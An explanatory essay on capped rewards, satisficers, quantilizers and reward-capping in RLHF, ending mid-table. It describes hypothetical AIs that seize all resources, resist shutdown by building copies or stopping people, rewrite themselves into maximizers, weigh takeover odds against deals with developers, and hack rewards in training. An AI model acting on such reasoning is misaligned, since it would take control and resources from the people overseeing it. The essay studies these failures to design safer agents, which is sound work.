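A maximizer that is certain it has 40 units of x is indifferent among all the outcomes that reach the cap. If it is even slightly uncertain how much x it has, taking everything becomes its single best option.

Suppose the maximizer commits m of the 100 units to x, but the amount of x that results is uncertain. That amount follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 5, so it lands within 5 units of m about two-thirds of the time. The other 100 − m units stay as y, and the reward is still min(x, 40).

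If the maximizer commits exactly 40 units, it has only a 50% chance of reaching the cap. With 50 units the chance is 97.7%, and with 60 it is 99.997%. Committing one more unit raises every possible result by one. That earns an extra point if the result would have been below 40, and nothing if it would have been above. The expected gain from the extra unit is therefore the probability of falling short:

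d/dm E[min(x, 40)] = P(x < 40)

| Units committed (m) | Chance of falling short | Expected reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 38.01 | 69.0 |
| 45 | 15.9% | 39.58 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 39.96 | 68.2 |
| 60 | 0.003% | 39.99996 | 65.3 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁻³³ | just under 40 | 40.0 |

The chance of falling short never reaches zero, so a maximizer with no penalty for using units commits all 100. People end up with 40 points, as they would without a cap. Going from 60 units to 100 raises the expected reward by less than 0.00004 points and leaves people 25 points worse off.

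Some margin is sensible, and people would want one too. Their expected utility is highest when the maximizer commits about 43 units, which gives them 69.4 points.

Even a small penalty on resource use stops the maximizer long before 100 units. If the penalty is 0.01 points per unit, it stops when the chance of falling short drops to 1%, at about 51.6 units, and people get 67.8 points. With a penalty of 0.001 it stops at 55.5 units, and with 0.0001 at 58.6. Each tenfold cut in the penalty adds only three or four units, compared with 23 for the smoothly saturating reward, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. A bonus of 0.001 points per unit of y has the same effect as a penalty of 0.001, so the maximizer uses 55.5 units of x, up from 40 when it was certain.

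All this assumes that some doubt remains however many units are committed. If the result could never miss by more than 10 units, committing 50 would fill the cap for certain, and every amount from 50 to 100 would tie again. Rounding can also bring the tie back, because a computer that stores the expected reward in the standard 64-bit format would round it to exactly 40 from about 79 units onwards.

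### A million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom argues that telling it to make exactly one million would not prevent this, because the AI can never rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. Continuing to act would then always have a higher expected utility than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point with a target of ten paperclips and gives Bostrom's name for the outcome, "infrastructure profusion".

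An exact target differs from a cap because making too many paperclips also misses it. The AI would therefore use its resources to become more certain of the count instead of making more paperclips, for example by building better counters and then machines to check the counters. In the 100-unit example, this means using y to shrink the standard deviation, and with 50 units committed, a cut from 5 to 4 lowers the expected shortfall from 0.042 points to 0.008.

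A bell curve understates Bostrom's problem, because the maximizer's doubts about its own memory don't fade as it produces more. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to only four in every ten units it counts being real. In that case, it would need all 100 units to have 40 real ones. Each extra unit is therefore worth at least 0.004 points (1% of 0.4), up to 100 units. A penalty of 0.01 points per unit still stops the maximizer at about 52.5 units, but a penalty of 0.001, which stopped it at 55.5 under the bell curve, no longer does.

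People have doubts like these too, but they rarely act on them for long because they care about other things. A shopkeeper may count the till twice, but a hundredth count would take time from those other things. An agent with only one goal has nothing else to spend its time on, so it may keep checking.

### The cauldron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a similar example in the 2016 MIRI talk *AI Alignment*. A robot gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, an enchanted broom with much the same job keeps pouring water until the cauldron overflows, even though the goal sounds harmless.

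One problem is that the score omits things people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. Yudkowsky adds that the score doesn't limit the robot's effort, because the robot can always make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. A robot with powerful enough technology might pour enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny gain in probability. Nate Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, points out that a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance.

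An all-or-nothing score like this one gives the maximizer more reason to commit extra units than the cap in the 100-unit example does. Suppose the maximizer gets 40 points if it has at least 40 units of x and nothing otherwise. With 50 units committed, one more is worth about 0.43 points, compared with 0.023 under min(x, 40), which gives nearly full credit for a near miss. If each committed unit subtracts 0.01 points, the maximizer commits about 57 units under the all-or-nothing score and 51.6 under min(x, 40).

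In Yudkowsky's version of the film, Mickey Mouse tries to switch the robot off and finds that it has built several others to fill the cauldron in case something happens to it. Switching off the first robot doesn't remove the others, which it built because they slightly raise the probability of a full cauldron, not because it has a survival instinct.

### Goals that have to stay met

A robot that must keep the cauldron full has a stronger reason to accumulate resources than one that must fill it once. Suppose the maximizer already has its 40 units of x and scores one point for each year that they last. Each year there is about a 1% chance that something destroys them. If the maximizer spends r of its remaining 60 units on defense, the yearly risk falls to 1%/(1 + r).

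With no defense, the x lasts 100 years on average. Each unit spent on defense adds another 100 years, so spending all 60 units makes it last 6,100 years. The designer capped the amount of x but not how long it lasts, so the maximizer has a new attribute to increase without limit.

If only the first ten years count, the x lasts an average of 9.5 of those years with no defense and 9.99 with all 60 units spent on defense. A penalty of 0.01 points per unit would then make the maximizer stop after about six units.

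People also threaten the x if they might switch the maximizer off or take the x to use for something else. An agent that has to keep its goal met for as long as possible has a reason to stop them, even if it doesn't want more than 40 units.

Soares contrasts such goals with a "task", which he defines as a goal bounded in space, time, fulfillability and the effort needed to fulfill it. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* similarly describes tasks as things an AI can accomplish once and for all. A cap on x bounds only fulfillability. The example also needs a ten-year limit to bound the time and a penalty for using resources to bound the effort. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold, could stop at 50 units without that penalty, but it might also accept turning itself into a maximizer.

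### Where a price could come from

One way to discourage each additional unit is to penalize side effects. Yudkowsky considers subtracting a measure of the robot's total impact on the world from its score, starting with a simple count of the things an action disturbs. This might work until the AI learns about gravity and concludes that moving anything affects every particle within reach of the effect. Every action then has the same penalty. In the 100-unit example, a large fixed penalty would not stop the maximizer, because only the additional penalty for the next unit matters.

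He then considers measuring how much the world differs from how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. But an AI that cured cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway, so that the death statistics stayed the same. And if any small disturbance eventually changes the weather completely, the atoms of the atmosphere would end up in different places whatever the AI did, so it might as well rearrange them as it likes.

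Human oversight can also deter a maximizer from committing more units, but only if people can stop it. Suppose each unit that it commits beyond 40 adds a 0.1% chance that people notice and confiscate all of its x. Each extra unit then lowers its expected score by about 0.04 points, so it stops near 49 units.

### Why a nearly full agent avoids gambles

A maximizer close to its cap is reluctant to take risks because it has very little to gain. Suppose it has committed 50 units and has an expected reward of 39.96. It could try to seize enough resources to be sure of 40 points, but it would get nothing if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. An uncapped maximizer with 50 of the 100 units would try to seize the rest at any chance of success above 50%.

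Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes deliberately giving AIs this kind of reluctance. They suggest training AIs to value wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which approaches 1 as w grows and reaches 0.9806 at $394. Suppose an AI like this has goals its developers didn't intend. It thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries, and a 51% chance of being paid as promised if it cooperates. If the takeover fails or people break their promise, it gets nothing. It would cooperate for $394, because 51% of 0.9806 is 0.5001, slightly more than 50% of 1. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

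More generally, the ceiling on such an AI's utility lets people make a deal with it whenever it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. If the AI instead valued wealth logarithmically, with no ceiling, it would prefer a 50% chance of anything over $1 million to a certain $1,000, even if losing left it with a single dollar. At a 10% chance of winning, the prize would have to exceed 10³⁰ dollars, but a large enough prize would still tempt it.

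Satiated agents might also stop working hard. Forethought replies that a utility function describes only which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work for another dollar. People work less for a dollar when they are rich partly because they dislike effort, and developers could probably train AIs to be indifferent to it. However, a dislike of effort is one thing that could stop a capped maximizer at 51.6 units. If developers remove it, they need something else to stop the maximizer, such as the risk of losing what it has.

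### Enough to gain, but never safe enough

The utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) stays below 1 but has no lower bound. Once w is large, further gains add almost nothing to an agent's utility, but as w falls, each loss of the same size lowers its utility by more than the last.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the same function to train language models. In one test question, a model has $70,000 in the bank. It can take an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and it loses the $70,000 if the gamble fails. The first gamble scores higher under this function because losing $70,000 is so bad that only the probability of losing it, 14% or 22%, matters.

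The training used a written description of a risk-averse character and no questions in the test's format. In new formats, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the option the function favors in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46 to 57% for versions trained on the test's format. On two Gemma models, training on the test's format worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets. All four models also became more likely to prefer earlier rewards.

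An AI that cares this much about losses might try to take over to prevent them, much as the robot guards its cauldron. Forethought imagines an AI that cares only about the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a catastrophe unless the AI takes over. A takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success would cut that risk to 10%.

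Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the AI would still cooperate, because it could spend its $394 on blue paperclips to offset some of the red ones. If it cooperates, there is a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe that it can offset and a 9.8% chance of one that it can't. The offset removes about 98% of the harm, which makes cooperating slightly better than not cooperating. They concede that the approach is a poor fit for an AI whose only goal is human welfare. Such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something worse.

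### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Developers may also find that an AI has unintended goals that are easy to satisfy. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that developers should usually satisfy these goals unless they catch the AI undermining their control. For instance, if an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one using almost no resources and without changing the version that people use.

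Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger is not a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and most people would lie or steal only if they had no other way to eat. He hopes that an AI that doesn't have to worry about its score would put more effort into work that people can't easily check, such as alignment research, and less into making the work look good.

To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a modest outcome for certain and a gamble. The gamble would give it a high chance, say 99%, of getting the thing it wants most among those they could easily provide, and a neutral outcome if it lost. Developers would adjust the modest outcome until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that outcome on every task unless they caught it subverting them.

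If all of the AI's unintended preferences are cheap ones, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is greater than

0.99 × its confidence that developers will keep paying.

If the AI is 90% confident that its developers will, this threshold is about 89%. The threshold for attempting a takeover falls to 9% for an AI that has the same confidence but gets only a tenth of what it wants.

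The method suits preferences that developers can satisfy again on each task. An AI that wants its weights stored permanently is harder to deal with, because developers can't honestly run repeated experiments on a decision they make only once. Mallen also considers preferences about distant places or the far future hard to satisfy, since developers have little control over either. Nobody can settle these preferences at the end of a task, which is also the problem with keeping the cauldron full.

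An AI may also misjudge its chances of success. Mallen notes that today's AIs often confidently attempt problems that are too hard for them. The method measures how the AI responds to a lottery with stated odds, but the AI might treat uncertainty about its own abilities differently.

### What is left when the cheap preferences are satisfied

Once one of an AI's motives is satiated, its other motives determine what it does. Developers want this if those other motives are good. But Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% easily satisfied preferences and 10% ambitious, harmful ones. Satisfying the easy ones would make it in effect 100% ambitious, except that it could still lose its payments if developers caught it misbehaving. He compares this to politics, where people who no longer struggle to find food have more time to organize a rebellion.

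In the 100-unit example, a small error in the maximizer's reward determined what it did once it reached the cap. An AI with a few ambitious goals is in a similar position, except that it had those goals all along and satiation gives them more influence. Mallen therefore wants developers to be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy before satisfying them. He admits this is harder than finding some that do.

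Even finding the preferences that are easy to satisfy is hard. When Mallen tried a version of his procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. It picked the guaranteed donation in one of the two conversations he reports and declined to choose in the other. An AI might deny having such preferences because it has none, or because it expects developers to disapprove of them.

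Satiation might also make an AI lazier. For example, it might give up sooner when its code keeps failing tests. Developers could train it to work hard again, but Mallen worries that this would cause something like hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to what they have and want more. The AI might then no longer be satisfied by any reward that is easy to provide.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* has since suggested that if flawed training is going to teach an AI to chase rewards, developers should steer this into a harmless liking for high scores, chosen in advance, that they can later satisfy with few resources. In early tests described in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, this failed in runs without a preparatory "warm start", where the models cheated as much after training as they had during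 it.

Mallen says satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution". An AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be more confident that a takeover would succeed than that its developers would keep their promises, and then even a small remaining gain would be enough to make it attempt one. Offering it more wouldn't help much, because it would already have 99% of what it wants. Forethought accepts that the same limit applies to risk-averse AIs, and hopes people can use deals with earlier, weaker AIs to work out how to align later ones.

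## Decision rules that accept good enough

A maximizer with a capped reward still looks for the single best option, and slight uncertainty about whether it has reached the cap is enough to make taking everything the best option. A designer can instead keep the reward and change how the agent chooses. The oldest decision rule of this kind is *satisficing*, in which the agent accepts any option whose expected score is at least a threshold c.

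The forum post *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* shows how easily a satisficer can be confused with a capped maximizer. Suppose U is the uncapped score and E is the expected value. A capped maximizer limits U to at most c before averaging and looks for the highest E[min(U, c)], while a satisficer averages the uncapped score and checks whether E[U] reaches c.

Suppose U is the amount of x in the 100-unit example and c is 40. As before, the resulting amount of x varies around the amount committed, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent can also stake all 100 units on a coin toss that yields 100 units of x or nothing.

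| Option | Expected x | Expected min(x, 40) | Satisficer | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit 39 units | 39 | 37.5 | Rejects | 68.7 |
| Commit 50 units | 50 | 39.96 | Accepts | 68.2 |
| Commit all 100 units | 100 | just under 40 | Accepts | 40.0 |
| Stake everything on the coin toss | 50 | 20 | Accepts | 20.0 |

The capped maximizer commits all 100 units. The satisficer can stop at 50, because the average already includes the chance of falling short and the satisficer doesn't need more certainty. But it can also accept the coin toss, because the surplus from a win makes up for getting nothing after a loss in the average. The capped maximizer ranks the coin toss last.

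### Simon and the price of a house

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people find the best option in complicated situations. They would have to know every alternative and its consequences and rank them all, and he saw no evidence that anyone makes these calculations. He suggested that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide that any price above $15,000 is satisfactory and take the first such offer. She would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers come one at a time, and working out the best price to hold out for requires almost complete knowledge of future offers.

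Accepting a good enough option can save a great deal of thought. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, but that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position can examine fewer than 100 of them. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he added that people who give up on the optimum can use a more realistic model of their problem.

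Simon's house seller stops looking because she can't easily do better, but a powerful AI might be able to. Simon also thought that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find. An AI that did the same, and always found satisfactory options easily, would keep raising its threshold until it was nearly a maximizer.

### Why a satisficer might turn into a maximizer

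Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer that can rewrite itself is about as dangerous as a maximizer. Suppose its threshold is an expected score of nine paperclips, and it has a plan that meets it. A paperclip maximizer would do at least as well as that plan, because it always makes the choice with the highest expected score. So the satisficer could also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier option.

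Several commenters objected that a satisficer whose prospects are already good enough has no reason to change itself. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is sure to satisfy it, while staying as it is might not. Another commenter then gave a case in which a satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, a coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or reaches a final, where she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expectation to the nine she wants.

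Sally's target is also the highest expectation that the game allows, so she must become a maximizer to reach it. If she wanted 8.5 paperclips, she could stay as she is. An ambitious threshold therefore forces a satisficer to become a maximizer, but a modest one, such as 40 in the 100-unit example, lets it either stay a satisficer or hand all 100 units to a maximizer.

One commenter wanted to build the agent's contentment into its utility function, so that paperclips past the ninth would add no utility. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It would have the same problems as any capped maximizer.

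Another commenter suggested giving the agent many thresholds, since maximizing one thing could make it miss the others. Armstrong pointed out that an agent can combine them into one score, the smallest margin by which it passes any of them, and accept any option whose expected score is above zero. Many thresholds are then no different from one. The commenter replied that people care about hundreds or thousands of things, and that the more of them an agent has to keep up, the harder it is to let an unlisted one collapse. This seems right for things that depend on each other, such as health and a clean water supply, but not for x and y in the 100-unit example, which compete for the same units.

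### Too many acceptable options

Armstrong later decided that the real problem was that nobody has defined what a satisficer does. The threshold determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent takes. A satisficer that can meet its target by pressing a button could press it now, or turn the universe into cream cheese first and press it afterwards. Designers would have to add the requirement that it do the minimum necessary, which they tend to assume it will do anyway.

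Simon had noticed the same gap in chess. A player who sees a forced checkmate plays it without looking for others, and Simon had no theory to predict which checkmate she would see first. It doesn't matter which one she plays, because every checkmate wins. In the 100-unit example, a satisficer accepts every commitment from 40 to 100 units. If it picks one of them at random, people get about 61 points on average, but they could get as few as 40.

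A maximizer with a hard cap also has ties, but a small penalty on effort breaks them. The same penalty does much less to narrow a satisficer's choices. If the penalty only lowers the expected score, commitments that still pass the threshold remain acceptable.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does specify how the agent chooses among acceptable options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and draws one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. If the base distribution describes human behavior, the quantilizer imitates people at q = 1. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions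 people might take.

Its main guarantee follows from one fact. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves, a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

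This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to write down.

Suppose people have divided the 100 units 1,000 times. In 999 cases they made between 20 and 45 units of x, spread evenly over that range, and left the rest as y. In the remaining case, somebody turned everything into x, which was a disaster. The quantilizer ranks the cases by x, the only thing its proxy measures. With q = 0.1, it keeps the top 100 cases, which are the all-x case and the 99 ordinary cases with the most x, and picks one at random. The chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, which is the most the bound allows.

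| q | Chance that all the y is gone | Average x | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 32.6 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 38.9 | 69.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 44.3 | 69.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 50.4 | 66.7 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 | 40.0 |

With q = 0.1, people get nearly the best possible 71.0 points, although the proxy omits y and has no cap. But a designer who watches only the proxy sees it improve in every row. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

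The bound helps with rare disasters but hardly at all with routine losses. In this example, people use up about 12.6 units of y on average, so the bound allows a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to use up 126, though only 80 exist. The quantilizer actually uses 24.3, a number kept low by the range of things people ordinarily do rather than by the bound.

### How much the guarantee is worth

According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's second theorem shows that no other rule gives a better guarantee than quantilization when all anyone knows is that the base distribution has a limited expected cost. The post also describes a simpler way to get almost the same result: sample N actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is sampled, so this makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In the example, taking the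 best of ten gives a 1% chance of disaster, the same as q = 0.1.

A quantilizer's guarantee covers only harm. Suppose ordinary actions have large effects on y, some good and some bad, that cancel out on average. A quantilizer that selects on x could keep much of the harm and lose the good. Carey shows that if an action's omitted value has no limit in either direction, only imitating people has a performance guarantee. If the omitted value has a lower limit but no upper limit, a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than that of imitating people or of maximizing the proxy.

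Quantilization also gives weaker protection when decisions are repeated. With q = 0.1 for each decision, a particular pair of decisions can be 100 times as likely as it would be if people made both, and a particular sequence of six can be a million times as likely. The bound for one decision therefore doesn't protect against harm that comes from the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions with an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent.

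A quantilizer might also build a maximizer. MIRI considers this less likely than with a satisficer, because a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hardly ever delegate a task to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do it either. *Embedded Agency* points out, though, that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

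*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to favor larger sets of options under most goals. A quantilizer also needs a base distribution, and one that treats every possible action alike contains no information about what people would avoid. A distribution based on human behavior does, but Forethought still regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

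Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the real goal. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations: 901 for a car that has to get out of a valley, 3,835 for a hopping robot and 380 for a pinball game. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three tasks. The car, rewarded for being far to the right, stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. The robot, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scores points indefinitely.

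The quantilizers beat these maximizers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing, but they provide little evidence for the theory, because its guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

### Aiming at a range

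A satisficer can become a maximizer because no score is too high for it. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered agents that want their expected score to fall within a range, say between 4 and 6, so a score can be too high for them.

His example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. One is removed at random, and the agent picks from the remaining two. It could plan to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. Each pair is equally likely, so this plan has an expected score of 5, which is in the range. Reversing all three choices also gives 5. But every plan with a consistent ranking of the three actions has an expected score outside the range. A maximizer always has a consistent ranking, so becoming one would put this agent's expected score outside the range.

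A commenter asked what would stop the agent from gathering resources to become ever more certain of staying in its range. Armstrong replied that it has no need to, since the range applies to the expected score, and a 90% chance of 1 point and a 10% chance of nothing is an expected score of 0.9. But the design doesn't forbid it. The agent can also mix an extreme plan with a deliberately bad one. In the 100-unit example, it could aim for between 35 and 45 expected units of x by taking all 100 units with 40% probability and none with 60% probability. That averages 40 units, and people get 40 points either way. Armstrong conceded that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect, and that it would usually rewrite itself into something else very quickly.

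*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this kind of goal. The designer chooses several quantities to measure, none of which the agent should maximize, and an *aspiration set*, the region where their expected totals should fall. One example in the paper is buying ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most €1 each.

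With a single measure, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from every situation. At each step it picks an action freely. If the target is within the range of totals that action can lead to, the agent can take it. If those totals are too high, the agent randomizes between that action and one that leads to lower totals, with probabilities that bring the average back to the target. It then sets a new target for the situation it ends up in and repeats the process. Suppose the target is 40 expected units of x and the action it picked leads to 60. The agent could choose with equal probability between that action and one that leads to 20. The expected total is then 40, but people get about 60.5 points on average instead of the 71.0 they would get from 40 units for certain.

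Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals always fall within the aspiration set if that set is reachable. The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent never returns to the same state, and that the agent's model of the world is correct. It covers only averages, so the coin toss counts as a success.

The designer can also set a target range for a probability. An agent whose target is a 95% to 97% chance of filling a cauldron has no reason to add more water to raise that chance to 99.99%. If an agent starts out as a satisficer, with a target range that runs from a threshold up to the maximum, its later ranges may stop short of the maximum. It then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

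Since many plans reach the target, the agent can choose among them on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring plans that stay close to a default policy learned from people and plans with less variable results, which would count against the coin toss. They also suggest avoiding situations in which a malfunctioning agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise using these criteria to weight a random choice rather than strictly optimizing any of them, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

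### What keeps y from being used up

If the score, thresholds and targets all leave out y, the amount of y left under a satisficer depends entirely on how the agent picks among acceptable options. If it takes the first one it finds, and the options that use little y come first, most of the y remains, but the rule doesn't ensure that order.

An aspiration-based agent has a ceiling on expected x. If the ceiling is 45, the agent can't turn all the y into x with certainty. It could still destroy the y, or use it for something nobody measures, and keep expected x on target. A designer who thought of y and could measure it could add a target for it, such as at least 50 expected units, and the guarantee would then cover y too.

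A quantilizer can protect y even if nobody thought to specify it, because the people whose actions make up the base distribution care about y and usually avoid depleting it. Carey's version of the theory relies on this, since it lets the designer leave something out of the instructions if the demonstrations show it. If people habitually deplete y, the quantilizer will too. The protection also weakens as the task gets harder. If success requires something that people would do only once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million, and the quantilizer may then do something disastrous up to a million times as often as people would.

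An aspiration-based agent would get some of the same information about y from Dima and colleagues' preference for staying close to a default policy. But that preference would be one consideration among several, and it would not set a limit like 1/q on how far the agent can depart from what people do.

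## Experiments with capped rewards in AI training

Quantilizers and satisficers change how an agent chooses between options. Another approach keeps an algorithm that maximizes a score but caps the score. Several groups have tried this with language models.

The experiments modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can teach chatbots to write overly long answers. In RLHF, a learning algorithm adjusts the language model over thousands of steps to make it more likely to write the kinds of answers that the reward model scores highly. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. Developers often also subtract a penalty from the reward for drift, meaning how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the starting model. They measure drift as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty works much like the small penalty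 on change in the 100-unit example.

### Proxy points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, worked out how much of each reward was useful, then trained a model to collect that much and no more. They had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue excerpts from everyday conversations, and scored each reply with two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, with credit for synonyms and similar phrasing. The other reward measures whether the reply has the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. Because human ratings would have been expensive, they used an average of several other automatic measures of language quality and variety as a stand-in for true utility.

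They first trained models on each of two rewards alone, with no penalty for drift, and plotted quality against the reward. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They call the reward at the peak the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards can be correlated, they also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two found separately.

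They then trained new models towards these points with *Lagrange multipliers*, weights that adjust automatically during training. The training keeps each model as close as possible to the original GPT-2, on the condition that each reward reaches its proxy point. While a reward is below its point, its weight rises and the model learns to collect more of it. When the reward is above its point, the weight falls and training goes back to reducing drift from GPT-2. In the 100-unit example, this is like requiring the maximizer to bring x to 40 with the least possible change, which gives the best state, 40 units of x and 60 of y.

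Moskovitz and colleagues compared several versions of the condition. Requiring each reward to be at least at its proxy point, or exactly at it, gave better quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The exact version did slightly better, perhaps because the "at least" version let the intent reward rise past its proxy point. A third version, the closest of the three to a capped reward, kept maximizing the rewards but with a ceiling at the proxy points. It did worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

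Setting the targets 10% above or below the proxy points made the results worse. With lower targets, quality improved faster at first but leveled off too early. With higher targets, the model kept collecting reward after it had stopped being useful. Training with targets set exactly at the proxy points also held up better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long.

The self-adjusting weights can swing back and forth. Suppose the maximizer in the 100-unit example loses 0.001 points for every unit it moves and gains w points for every unit of x. If w is slightly above 0.001, it turns everything into x, and if w is slightly below, it changes nothing. If the maximizer held 100 units a quarter of the time and 20 units otherwise, the average amount of x would be 40, but people would get 51.8 points on average instead of 71.0. The swings are milder in real training, because a model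 changes gradually and the drift penalty grows faster the further the model has moved. But Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is guaranteed to converge only for averages over the course of training, and people use the final model.

The experiment was small, with one old model, two rewards and no human judges. The method also needs some access to true utility to locate the peak. Moskovitz and colleagues made this easier with a version that searches for the proxy points within a single training run, checking quality as it goes.

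### The same method with a learned reward

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constraint on reward models trained on comparisons, like those that chatbot developers use. They used a "gold" reward model with about 8 billion parameters in place of people. With it they labeled 30,000 examples, then trained smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They trained a chatbot using the smaller models as proxies and evaluated the results with the gold model.

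The constraint held the proxy reward close to its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Many different answers can earn the same proxy score, so the model can still move among them when the score is fixed, just as a maximizer that has reached its cap can end up in a better or worse state. Dai and colleagues concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for when optimization has gone too far. They implemented the constraint themselves to compare it with their own method, so a more carefully tuned version might have done better.

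Their own method tries to keep the chatbot's output similar to the examples from which the reward model learned, without changing the size of the reward. During training, it gives the lowest possible value to any word that would be out of place in those examples. This method reached the highest gold reward in their experiments.

### Rewards that level off

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward model's score for a new answer, subtracts its score for a reference answer from the original model, and passes the difference z through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer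 the new answer to the reference.

The sigmoid saturates smoothly, so it doesn't change which single answer ranks highest, but it does change which mixture of answers has the best average. Suppose the language model has found a trick that makes one answer in ten score 50 points above the reference, while the rest score the same as the reference. The trick raises the average raw score by 5 points. A genuine improvement that adds 2 points to every answer raises it by only 2, so the trick earns the higher raw reward. With the sigmoid, the trick averages 0.55 and the genuine improvement averages 0.88.

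Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts and compared the sigmoid with several other methods. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the model it started from, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Comparisons won | Average answer length (starting model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
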